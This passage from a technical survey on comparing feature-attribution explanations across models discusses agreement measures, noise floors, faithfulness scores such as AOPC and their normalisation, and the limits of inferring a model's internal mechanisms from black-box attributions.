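In the top row, one model responds twice as strongly to every word, and none of the measures reflects this difference. In the middle row, the models agree about one dominant word but rank the other three in opposite orders. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity mostly reflect the dominant word. In the bottom row, the models rank the words in opposite orders, but the cosine similarity is 0.98 because all the attributions are large and positive. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's mean.

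Rank correlation has a different weakness. It gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. If two models rank the top three words of a 23-word text identically, but the other 20 words have attributions close to zero and fall in random order, the expected rank correlation is only 0.34.

Top-k overlap ignores everything below the cut-off. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, select the top units by absolute size, so a word that supports the answer in one explanation and opposes it in the other still counts as shared. They therefore add stricter versions that require the same sign, the same rank or both. Requiring the same rank can be too strict. If two explanations rank the same eleven top words identically, moving the last word to first place in one of them changes all eleven ranks and drops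 the agreement from 1 to 0, although the words are still the same.

### Top-k overlap and the number of units

Two random rankings of $n$ units share, on average, $k/n$ of their top $k$. Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Any two sets of 5 out of 7 features share at least 3, so the overlap is always at least 0.60, and random rankings average 0.71. For AG News, a collection of news texts, they used the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text, so random rankings would overlap by about 0.25. Two gradient-based methods reached an overlap of 0.61 on AG News, which is well above chance there but would be below chance on COMPAS.

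An auditor can put overlaps on a common scale by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the maximum possible gain:

$$\frac{o - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

For an overlap $o$ of 0.61 and a chance level of 0.25, this gives 0.48. Many studies instead report Jaccard similarity, the number of shared units divided by the number of units in at least one set. It equals $o/(2-o)$ for sets of equal size, so the chance level for the top quarter is about 0.14.

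The chance level also depends on which units could have been selected. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, compared the ten words with the highest attributions for one classifier on posts from different platforms. Between the training data and Twitter, 14 of 16 comparisons had no words in common. They give a chance level of about 0.0001, based on a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, but only words that occurred in the 200 sampled posts per platform could be selected. Ten words from a large vocabulary are also a small sample of a model's behaviour, and two long lists can be clearly correlated without sharing any of their top ten.

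Choosing units by a threshold instead of a fixed $k$ creates another problem, because the sets can differ in size. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave language models the same token twice in a row and recorded whether they would repeat it again. He first compared models by counting the tokens on which they differed. Across 66 pairs of models, this count correlated at 0.91 with the combined size of the two models' sets of repeating tokens, so it mostly measured how many tokens each model repeated rather than which ones. Comparing all words with an attribution above 0.1 could mislead an auditor in the same way.

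### Layers of the noise floor

The noise floor is the disagreement between explanations that appears when the model, or its training recipe, is the same. An auditor can measure it by repeating the calculation and changing one thing at a time. Whether a change counts as noise depends on the claim being tested.

| What changes | When it counts as noise |
|---|---|
| The random sample of coalitions | Always |
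| The sampled answers | Always |
| The attribution method | If the claim is not limited to one method |
| The training seed | If the claim is about a training recipe or an architecture |

The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

Coalition sampling is the easiest layer to measure because it requires only repeated runs on the same model and input. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times per text and found steadier scores for sentences than for tokens. The median Jaccard similarity between the top-scoring quarters of units was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences, on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of this gap may come from the measure. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two runs agree either completely or not at all. With few enough units, the auditor can remove sampling noise entirely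 by evaluating every coalition.

If a model returns only text, each repetition should also sample new answers. Even a model that returns probabilities may give different outputs from different providers, because they can run the same weights at different numerical precision. Vera Zúñiga recorded the most likely next token after a repeated token at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. Changing the precision changed the result for 2% of the tokens in one model and for 80% in another. For Pythia-410m, the two precisions agreed on 71% of the tokens, while the original model and a version trained on deduplicated data agreed on 64%. Without the 71% figure, a reader might attribute all of the disagreement between the two versions to the training data. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise floor on the models they are comparing, because it can differ widely between models.

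### Classifiers that predict alike but rank words differently

Retraining usually adds more disagreement than repeated runs do. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of the layers above a pretrained encoder. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to 88–98% of the test texts, and the researchers compared explanations only on those texts.

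The top quarters of tokens still differed. For SHAP, their Jaccard similarity averaged 0.65 over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, meaning they shared about 79% of their tokens. In one example using gradient attributions, both classifiers labeled a review of "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One classifier's top six tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

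Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose upper layers had random weights.

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and random upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

With the first three methods, which use gradients, a classifier's explanations resembled those of an untrained copy about as much as those of another trained classifier. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases. SHAP's score of 29 is still about twice the chance level, presumably because the copies shared an encoder.

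The paper calls the trained classifiers "almost functionally equivalent", but agreement on labels for complete texts is a weaker property than functional equivalence. If two models return the same score for every coalition, their exact Shapley values must be equal. So the differences in the SHAP results come from coalition sampling or from real differences in how the classifiers respond to partial texts. Real differences are plausible because reviews are often redundant. If several words praise the film, two classifiers can assign the same label based on different words.

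For an auditor choosing between two particular models, a difference caused by the seed is a real difference, but it is noise if the auditor wants to attribute it to architecture, because another seed could have changed it. The figure of 65 probably understates seed variation for models trained from scratch, since the classifiers started from the same encoder.

The training method also affects this layer. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared four initialisations of one classifier, using attributions based on attention weights. The Jaccard similarities between the top quarters of these attributions were 0.33–0.44 with ordinary training and 0.41–0.56 with a method designed to make explanations more robust. Larger units do not reliably improve agreement. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues found better agreement on sentences than on tokens for film reviews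 and medical abstracts, but on Wikipedia articles differently initialised classifiers agreed 4 to 25 points less on sentences than on tokens.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

Krishna and colleagues explained the same predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a text classifier, LIME had rank correlations of about 0.4–0.6 with other methods, and KernelSHAP had correlations of about 0.2–0.4. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs when the units were regions from existing segmentation maps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when the units were single pixels, the gradient-based methods Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

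More model runs will not remove this kind of disagreement, because the methods measure different things. In the "not good" example, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value for "good" had opposite signs, even though both were computed exactly. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them considered attribution values from different methods not directly comparable. An auditor should therefore use the same method for both models, then repeat the whole comparison with another method and check which differences remain.

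The same explanation method may not work equally well on both models. On tabular data, explanation methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control in training. If LIME and SHAP agree on one model but not on the other, the auditor's conclusions about the second model depend more on the choice of method.

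### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise lowers the correlation between two models even if their underlying attributions match. The correction for attenuation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be without noise. It requires each model's reliability, the correlation between two independent repetitions of the measurement. If $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities, then

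$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_A\, \rho_B}}.$$

If the observed correlation is 0.54 and the reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.54 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.75. The formula works because independent errors increase the variance of each model's attributions but not the covariance between them.

It depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are unrelated to the true attributions and to the other model's errors. If the auditor uses the same random coalitions for both models, they may share errors, which can raise the observed correlation.
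- The repetitions measure the same thing with the same amount of noise.
- The reliabilities come from the same kind of inputs as the correlation.
- The measure is Pearson correlation. The formula does not apply to top-k overlap.

The correction does not remove systematic errors. If black patches disrupt one model in every run, its attributions can be highly reliable and still reflect the patches. The result is also sensitive to the reliability estimates. If the lower reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.64, the corrected correlation would be 0.85. With small samples, it can exceed 1. Reducing the noise is therefore better than correcting for it. Averaging four independent runs would raise a reliability of 0.64 to about 0.88.

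The meaning of the corrected figure depends on what varies between repetitions. If only the sampled coalitions vary, it estimates how well these two models agree. If the repetitions are copies of each model trained with different seeds, it estimates how well the two training recipes agree, and a value close to 1 means that models from different recipes agree about as well as models from the same recipe.

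### Agreement that any two models would show

Noise can hide agreement, but correlations can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Most models respond little to "the" and strongly to "not", and a photograph's empty corners rarely affect its classification. Two models can therefore have similar attributions even if they share only basic competence.

An auditor can estimate this trivial agreement by making up explanations that involve no model. One could score each word by its position in the text, and another by its rarity in a large corpus. If both models' attributions correlate strongly with such a baseline $z$, the partial correlation shows how much agreement remains:

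$$r_{AB \cdot z} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Az}\, r_{Bz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{Az}^2)(1 - r_{Bz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two models' explanations correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 each with word rarity. The partial correlation controlling for word rarity is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17, so most of the agreement would be expected if both models simply responded to rare words.

The average attribution over many models is a stronger baseline because it includes everything that is generally important across models. The average must exclude the two models being compared. Subtracting the mean of just those two would leave residuals that are exact negatives of each other, so their correlation would be −1 whatever the data. Subtracting the average of the other models also removes real dependence that all the models share, so the result shows only whether the two models are more alike than models in general.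 The auditor should report this result alongside the original correlation.

Matched shuffling is another option. Vera Zúñiga checked whether two versions of Pythia-410m agreed on the next token merely because some tokens are common. When he replaced the predicted tokens with random ones of similar frequency, agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.14. For attributions, the auditor could swap scores between words with similar frequency and position and recalculate the correlation. Shuffling scores freely across all words would be a weaker test, because any model that distinguishes "not" from "the" would pass it.

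### A correlation of 0.93 between language models

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 people's answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire and asked the models to predict those people's answers to nine other questionnaires. They report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.934 between different models' attributions to the 20 items, and conclude that the models independently reach the same strategy.

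These attributions come from the models' reasoning traces, not from removing items. Four other language models read each trace and listed the items it had relied on for each prediction, and Liu and colleagues averaged the four readings. The correlation therefore shows that the traces, as other language models read them, refer to similar items. A model's answer may still depend on an item its trace never mentions. Liu and colleagues note that the faithfulness of such reasoning is contested.

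The paper is also unclear about which pairs went into the average. The main text describes comparing different reasoning models, but the appendix describes comparing all combinations of a reasoning model and a reader. If all five reasoning models in the paper were included, there would be 190 such pairs. In 30 of them, two readers would be interpreting the same model's traces, so those pairs would measure agreement between readers.

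The larger problem is that the paper reports no baseline for the 0.934. The questionnaire measures five traits with four items each, and anyone predicting answers about anxiety would look at the neuroticism items. Suppose two models each give 80% of the attribution to those four items and spread the rest evenly over the other 16. One model gives the four items 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15, and the other gives them 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. The correlation between the models is zero within the four items but 0.92 over all 20, because both give the neuroticism items much more attribution than the rest.

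Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared the attributions with the weights of a regression trained on the human answers. The correlation was 0.98 for the five traits but only 0.21 for single items, and they conclude that the models identify the right trait but do not distinguish well between its items. They also tested a program that scores how similar the items' wording is. Its weights had a correlation with the models' attributions of 0.79 for traits and 0.09 for items, so similarity of wording alone does not explain the item-level agreement between models. But this comparison was meant to test whether the models resemble people or a text-matching program, and a baseline that gives equal weight to all four items of the relevant trait would be harder to beat. It would also be useful to correlate one model's attributions for the anxiety questionnaire with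 another model's attributions for a different questionnaire. If that correlation were also high, much of the agreement would be unrelated to the particular prediction.

### When architecture, tokeniser, data and size vary together

Even when two models differ by more than their noise floors, the auditor doesn't know why, because public models rarely differ in just one respect. A developer who chooses a new architecture often changes the tokeniser, the training data and the number of parameters as well. These differences are confounded, meaning they vary together, so the comparison cannot attribute the effect to any one of them. If all the models with one architecture share a tokeniser, and all the models with the other architecture share a different one, no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects, however many inputs the auditor tests. The same limit applies to the similarities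 between model families in ABLE.

Vera Zúñiga's study of repeated tokens shows how the choice of models affects what a comparison can find. In this study, "attribution" means identifying a model's family, not scoring parts of an input. He first compared twelve models by which token they predicted after a repeated token. Eleven of the twelve used a GPT-NeoX or GPT-2 vocabulary, so family and tokeniser were practically the same variable. He then expanded the set to 19 models with seven tokeniser groups. Mean agreement was 0.20 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and 0.12 higher for pairs with the same tokeniser. Family was the better predictor, but he does not claim that the tokeniser has no effect.

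None of the families added to the set had two members, so the method could still be scored only on the original twelve models. It assigned ten of them to the right family. More varied models also have less in common. Adding one model with a small non-Latin vocabulary would have cut the number of strings that were single tokens in every model from 3,471 to 152. Using shared words avoids this particular loss, since words do not have to be single tokens.

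For a claim about architecture, the original twelve models are in some ways the better set. All were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and they included both transformers and recurrent models, which process a text step by step. Data and vocabulary therefore varied less than architecture. The method's only two errors in this set were Mamba models that it assigned to RWKV, another recurrent family, which suggests that architecture matters. However, the evidence that recurrent models resemble each other comes from four models in two families. A hybrid of the two architectures that would have been a useful test failed to load. Vera Zúñiga also notes that the study cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training schedule or other settings.

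### Designs that could isolate the architecture

The most direct design is to train models specifically for the comparison, using all four combinations of two architectures and two tokenisers. All are trained on the same data in the same order, with similar numbers of parameters and several seeds per combination. Five seeds per combination would require 20 models. The table gives invented mean correlations between attributions for the same words.

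| Pair of models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, same tokeniser, different seed | 0.80 |
| Same architecture, different tokeniser | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, same tokeniser | 0.62 |
| Different architecture, different tokeniser | 0.57 |

Here, changing the tokeniser lowers the correlation by 0.06 and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.18. An auditor comparing two public models would typically see only the bottom row. The result supports a claim about architecture if the drop of about 0.18 appears with both tokenisers and is large compared with the variation between seeds. The auditor should also check the seed correlations for each architecture, because if one is much less consistent than the other, its noise alone will lower the correlation between them.

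Size is harder to match because two architectures with the same number of parameters may need different amounts of computation or reach different accuracy, and no design can equalise all three. Training each architecture in several sizes shows whether the difference in explanations persists when the smaller model of one architecture is as accurate as the larger model of the other. All models have to be compared using the same units, removal operator and output score, and the difference should persist when the comparison is repeated with a second removal operator.

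Few auditors can train 20 large models. Small models can provide evidence about the architectures at that size, but the effect may change with scale. For models behind an API, where neither the training data nor retrained copies are available, auditors can only draw conclusions about the particular models they compared rather than their architectures.

### Inputs as the independent observations

A comparison on 200 texts of 50 words produces 10,000 pairs of attributions, but pairs from the same text are not independent, because the words share the same coalitions and output and their Shapley values must add up to a fixed total. If the attributions within a text have a correlation of $c$, then $m$ words per text inflate the variance of an average by a factor of $1 + (m-1)c$. With 50 words and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so the 10,000 pairs carry about as much information as 930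 independent ones.

Pooling all the words can also change the result itself. Suppose two models read two texts of two words each:

| Text | First model | Second model | Correlation within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 9 | 9, 11 | −1 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | −1 |

In both texts, the models disagree about which word matters more, but the correlation over all four words is 0.91 because both models respond more strongly to the first text. The auditor should therefore calculate agreement for each input separately and then average the results, as Krishna and colleagues do. To get a confidence interval, the auditor can resample whole inputs and repeat the calculation. Versions of the same text, such as a note with different names, should stay together in the resampling.

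Using more inputs makes the result more precise only for the models tested. With 10,000 texts, an auditor can measure the difference between one transformer and one recurrent model very accurately, but still has only one example of each architecture. The strength of a claim about architectures also depends on the number of separately trained models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, but these are not 66 independent observations, because each model appears in eleven pairs.

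## Comparing how faithful the explanations of different models are

Two models' attributions can also differ because one attribution describes its model badly. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual test removes units from highest attribution to lowest and records how far the output score falls. If the output depends on the top-ranked units, the score should fall quickly.

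### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be an order of the $n$ units. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score over all steps:

$$\text{AOPC}_m(r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ v_m(N) - v_m(N \setminus \{r_1, \dots, r_i\}) \right]$$

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-ranked unit is removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked unit is removed first, and lower is better because removing units that the attribution ranks low should have little effect on the model's output. Many studies remove only a few fixed fractions of the units, such as the top 10%, 20% and 50%, instead of averaging over every step.

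Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the example of a model that adds up four units with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. These weights are also the correct attributions. The score of the complete input is 1, and it falls as follows:

| Units removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

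If another model's attributions reach a comprehensiveness of 0.90, that doesn't necessarily make its explanation more trustworthy or make it the better model where explanations matter. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) makes a similar inference from scores to model quality using a different faithfulness measure, which it recommends for choosing models in high-stakes settings. Its evidence includes correlations of about 0.8 between faithfulness and published accuracy, but these come from only three models.

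### Perfect attributions with different scores

A second model in *Normalized AOPC* also adds up the four units, but with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its attributions have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35, both better than the first model's, even though both models' attributions are perfect. The second model scores better only because it relies mostly on one unit, so most of the fall in its output comes at the first step.

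Interactions between units also change the range of possible scores. The table shows the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can reach.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 for unit 1 or 2, plus 0.3 for unit 3 or 4 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for units 1 and 2 together, plus 0.3 for units 3 and 4 together | 0.65 | 0.925 |

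The worst possible order for the last model scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible order for the third.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC}_m(r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}_m(r) - \text{AOPC}_m^{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_m^{\max} - \text{AOPC}_m^{\min}}$$

The correct attributions of both additive models now have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

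The exact version searches all $n!$ orders, about 479 million for 12 units. An auditor can get the same limits with far fewer model runs, because the score depends only on which units are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. The auditor needs to run the model only once on each of the $2^n$ coalitions (4,096 for 12 units), and can then work out the best order for each set of missing units from the best orders for the sets with one unit fewer. An auditor who has already run every coalition to calculate exact Shapley values needs no further runs.

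For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search. It starts by removing each unit on its own and keeps the $B$ partial orders with the largest total fall. It then extends each of these by each remaining unit, keeps the best $B$ again, and repeats until no units are left. A second search keeps the smallest falls to find the lower limit. This takes about $Bn^2$ runs. They double $B$ until the limits stop changing.

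### How normalisation changed the rankings

The study tested twelve classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Each model's developers had fine-tuned it on one of five datasets: film or business reviews (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp), news topics (AG News) or sentence pairs (SNLI). The study used eight attribution methods and removed tokens by replacing them with the mask token, or an end-of-text token for GPT-2.

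On Yelp reviews of up to 12 features, the upper limit of comprehensiveness was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but low for the second. Exact and approximate normalisation gave almost the same rankings on short texts. On longer texts, a beam size of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG News, which needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that AG News models have more groups of words that have an effect only when all of them are missing.

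The next table compares rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
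| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. The paper calls this pattern consistent across all datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. The figures for SNLI and AG News are also coarse, because only three of the models were trained for each, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

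Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever a comparison involves more than one model, even if the models differ only in their training seed.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

Normalisation gives all models the same minimum and maximum scores, but a correct attribution does not always reach the maximum. The third and fourth models above have the same exact Shapley values: 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Removing the units in that order gives the third model an AOPC of 0.60, its maximum, which normalises to 1. The fourth model gets 0.85, which normalises to only 0.73 because its best order breaks up both pairs in the first two steps. An auditor comparing the normalised scores would conclude that the fourth model's explanation is less faithful, although both sets of Shapley values are exact.

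Faithfulness scores can still differ between models after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best attribution method, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' assumptions, such as that features act independently, fit RoBERTa less well, but they did not test this.

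AOPC also uses only the order of the attributions. Attributions of 10 and 1 for two words get the same score as attributions of 1.1 and 1, so a high score does not show how much more one word matters than another.

The removal operator also remains a problem, though normalisation partly helps. In the earlier example, models G and H respond identically to a tumour, but each black region also lowers model H's score by 1. Removing the tumour first gives an AOPC of 3 for model G and 5 for model H. After normalisation both values are 1, because the extra fall in H's score is the same for every removal order. A response to the edit cancels out like this only if it depends solely on how many units are missing, because a response that depends on which units are missing can change which order is best.

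A strong response to the edit can also make all orders look alike. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SNLI were similar, probably because an end-of-text marker in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. When the limits are this close together, normalisation divides by a small number and magnifies any noise. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates attributions for six language models, warns that comparisons need identical perturbations. Identical perturbations are necessary but not sufficient, because the same edit can be ordinary for one model and out-of-distribution for another.

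### Multilingual and monolingual models

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models for English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They fine-tuned the models on three tasks per language and tested two attention-based and three gradient-based attribution methods. Accuracy was similar throughout, and the largest average gap was 3.1 percentage points.

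They divided each faithfulness score by the score of random attributions, so a value above 1 is better than chance. In their version, a higher sufficiency score is also better. The table gives the average difference between the multilingual and the monolingual model.

| Comparison | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT minus BERT | +0.072 | +0.100 |
| XLM-R minus RoBERTa | −0.100 | −0.226 |
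| XLM-R large minus RoBERTa | −0.186 | −0.197 |

The largest gap was in French, where comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for RoBERTa and 1.06 for XLM-R. Zhao and Aletras conclude that explanations become less faithful as the multilingual model gets larger. The evidence for this is mixed. The larger XLM-R widened the gap in sufficiency but not in comprehensiveness, and mBERT scored higher than the monolingual BERT models even though it has about 1.5 times as many parameters.

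Their other explanation is the tokeniser. XLM-R's splits 26% of the English words in their datasets, compared with 8% for RoBERTa's. Over English, Spanish and French, the difference in the average number of subwords per word had a correlation of −0.91 with the difference in comprehensiveness. However, this is based on six points, three for each model family, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the two families. The three points for XLM-R also use the faithfulness scores of the large version, which mixes the effects of tokeniser and size. (With the scores of the base version, the correlation would be −0.94, so this does not explain the result.)

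In a better test, Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa model's tokeniser, added new embeddings for the tokens XLM-R lacked, and kept its other weights as the starting point for fine-tuning. Averaged over the five attribution methods, comprehensiveness rose from 1.06 to 1.37 and sufficiency from 1.05 to 1.19, closing about 70% of the gap to the French model on both measures. The test covers one language and also changes the embeddings, but it is good evidence that tokenisation affects these scores.

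It does not show that tokenisation affects faithfulness, because the scores still have different limits for different models. Zhao and Aletras adjust for the score of an empty input and for random attributions, but neither adjustment makes the upper limit the same across models. In the two additive models above, a random order has an expected AOPC of 0.625. Dividing by that value gives the perfect attributions a comprehensiveness of 1.20 in one model and 1.44 in the other.

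The tokeniser can lower the upper limit directly. Suppose a model's output depends on one word in a text of ten. If every word is one token, removing the top 10% of tokens lowers the score by 1. If the tokeniser splits the important word into two pieces that contribute equally, there are eleven tokens, and removing the top one lowers the score by only 0.5. The attributions are correct in both cases. So the scores do differ, and much of the evidence about tokenisers still holds, but it does not follow that larger multilingual models have less faithful explanations. Testing that claim would require scores for whole words, normalised by each model's own limits.

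The study's second pair of measures, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, keeps or removes each token at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution. These measures showed almost no gap, but that may be because they are insensitive. For English, every soft comprehensiveness score lay between 1.17 and 1.22, regardless of model, task or attribution method.

Soft measures can also be biased. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attributions with a higher average keep more of the text, which can improve their sufficiency even if they rank the words no better. They therefore raise all attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected fraction of retained tokens is the same for every method. They designed this correction for comparing methods, but it may also help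 when comparing models, since their attributions can have different averages too.

### Realistic replacements for autoregressive models

Many autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, were not trained on mask markers, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh test faithfulness with fluent replacements. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps to reverse the classification. If that fails, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A more faithful attribution should require masking fewer tokens. The table gives the average percentage of masked tokens for the two versions of Gemma-2b on film reviews (SST-2), with Pythia-1.4B as the editor.

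| Attribution method | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 |

For the instruction-tuned version, the attribution methods ranked similarly under three different editors, but the rankings from deletion and from mask markers agreed poorly with those rankings and with each other. This is a good reason to prefer realistic replacements when comparing methods.

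The problem of limits also arises when comparing models. Gradient norms beat random attributions by 11 points in the fine-tuned version but by only 3 in the instruction-tuned one. They may describe the instruction-tuned version less faithfully, or its decisions may depend on more words, so that even the best choice of tokens would require more changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not measure the minimum number of changes needed.

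### Comparisons of newer models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the top-scoring tokens did.

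The order of two models can depend on the removal operator. For attention-based attributions on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% and Qwen 2.5 had 77.3% when the other tokens were deleted. When random tokens from other texts replaced them, Llama's win rate fell to 42.6% and Qwen's stayed at 77.5%. The replacement text is hardly fluent, so neither operator is clearly right, and an auditor could not tell from these results which model's explanations are more faithful.

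In 18 of 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method, the win rate under deletion was below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty also tested ten frontier models through their APIs, using reasoning steps as the units. A high raw score can hide a low win rate. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the win rate was only 20% because removing random steps damaged the output even more.

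Win rates are easier to compare across models than raw AOPC, but they still depend on the model. If many words carry the same evidence, random sets of words preserve the prediction about as well as the top-ranked words, so even a correct attribution will win only about half of the comparisons.

Their results also count against a simple link between tokenisation and faithfulness. GPT-2's tokeniser needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, and 1.8 times as many for French. Yet its attention-based attributions had a win rate of 65% in Hindi and 16% in French.

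Memorisation can also affect a model's score. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that models can write plausible text from memory after the relevant sentences are removed. If only one of two models has memorised a person's biography, removing the source text will change its answer less than the other model's, even if its attributions for the complete input were accurate.

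Findings conflict on whether explanations are more faithful for larger models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) cites one study in which LIME's explanations were more faithful for larger versions of DeBERTaV3, and another in which the results depended strongly on the dataset and attribution method. Results are also mixed for self-explanations, in which a model describes its own reasons in words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of model size was associated with a gain of 11.9 percentage points in faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found steady gains with size among Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. Because the model generates self-explanations as text, these results provide little evidence about the faithfulness of attributions that an auditor computes from outside the model.

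## What attributions can show about the models' internal workings

Of the four claims a researcher might make, the one about internal computation goes furthest beyond the evidence. An auditor calculates a black-box attribution entirely from the scores $v_m(S)$, so two models that return the same score for every coalition get the same attributions, whatever happens inside them. One could be a neural network with billions of parameters and the other a table that lists the network's output for each edited input.

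### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require an attribution method to give identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They call this requirement implementation invariance. They reason that training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, and an explanation of the output should not depend on which parameters it found.

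Some methods that use a model's internals do not meet the requirement. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output score backwards through the layers, using differences from a reference input instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these differences do not in general obey the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps used to compute them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that meet the requirement, and notes that attributions from methods that don't may carry information about the architecture.

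If an attribution method is implementation invariant, a difference in internal layout alone can't change its attributions. This makes the method useful for comparing models' behaviour but limits what it can show about their mechanisms.

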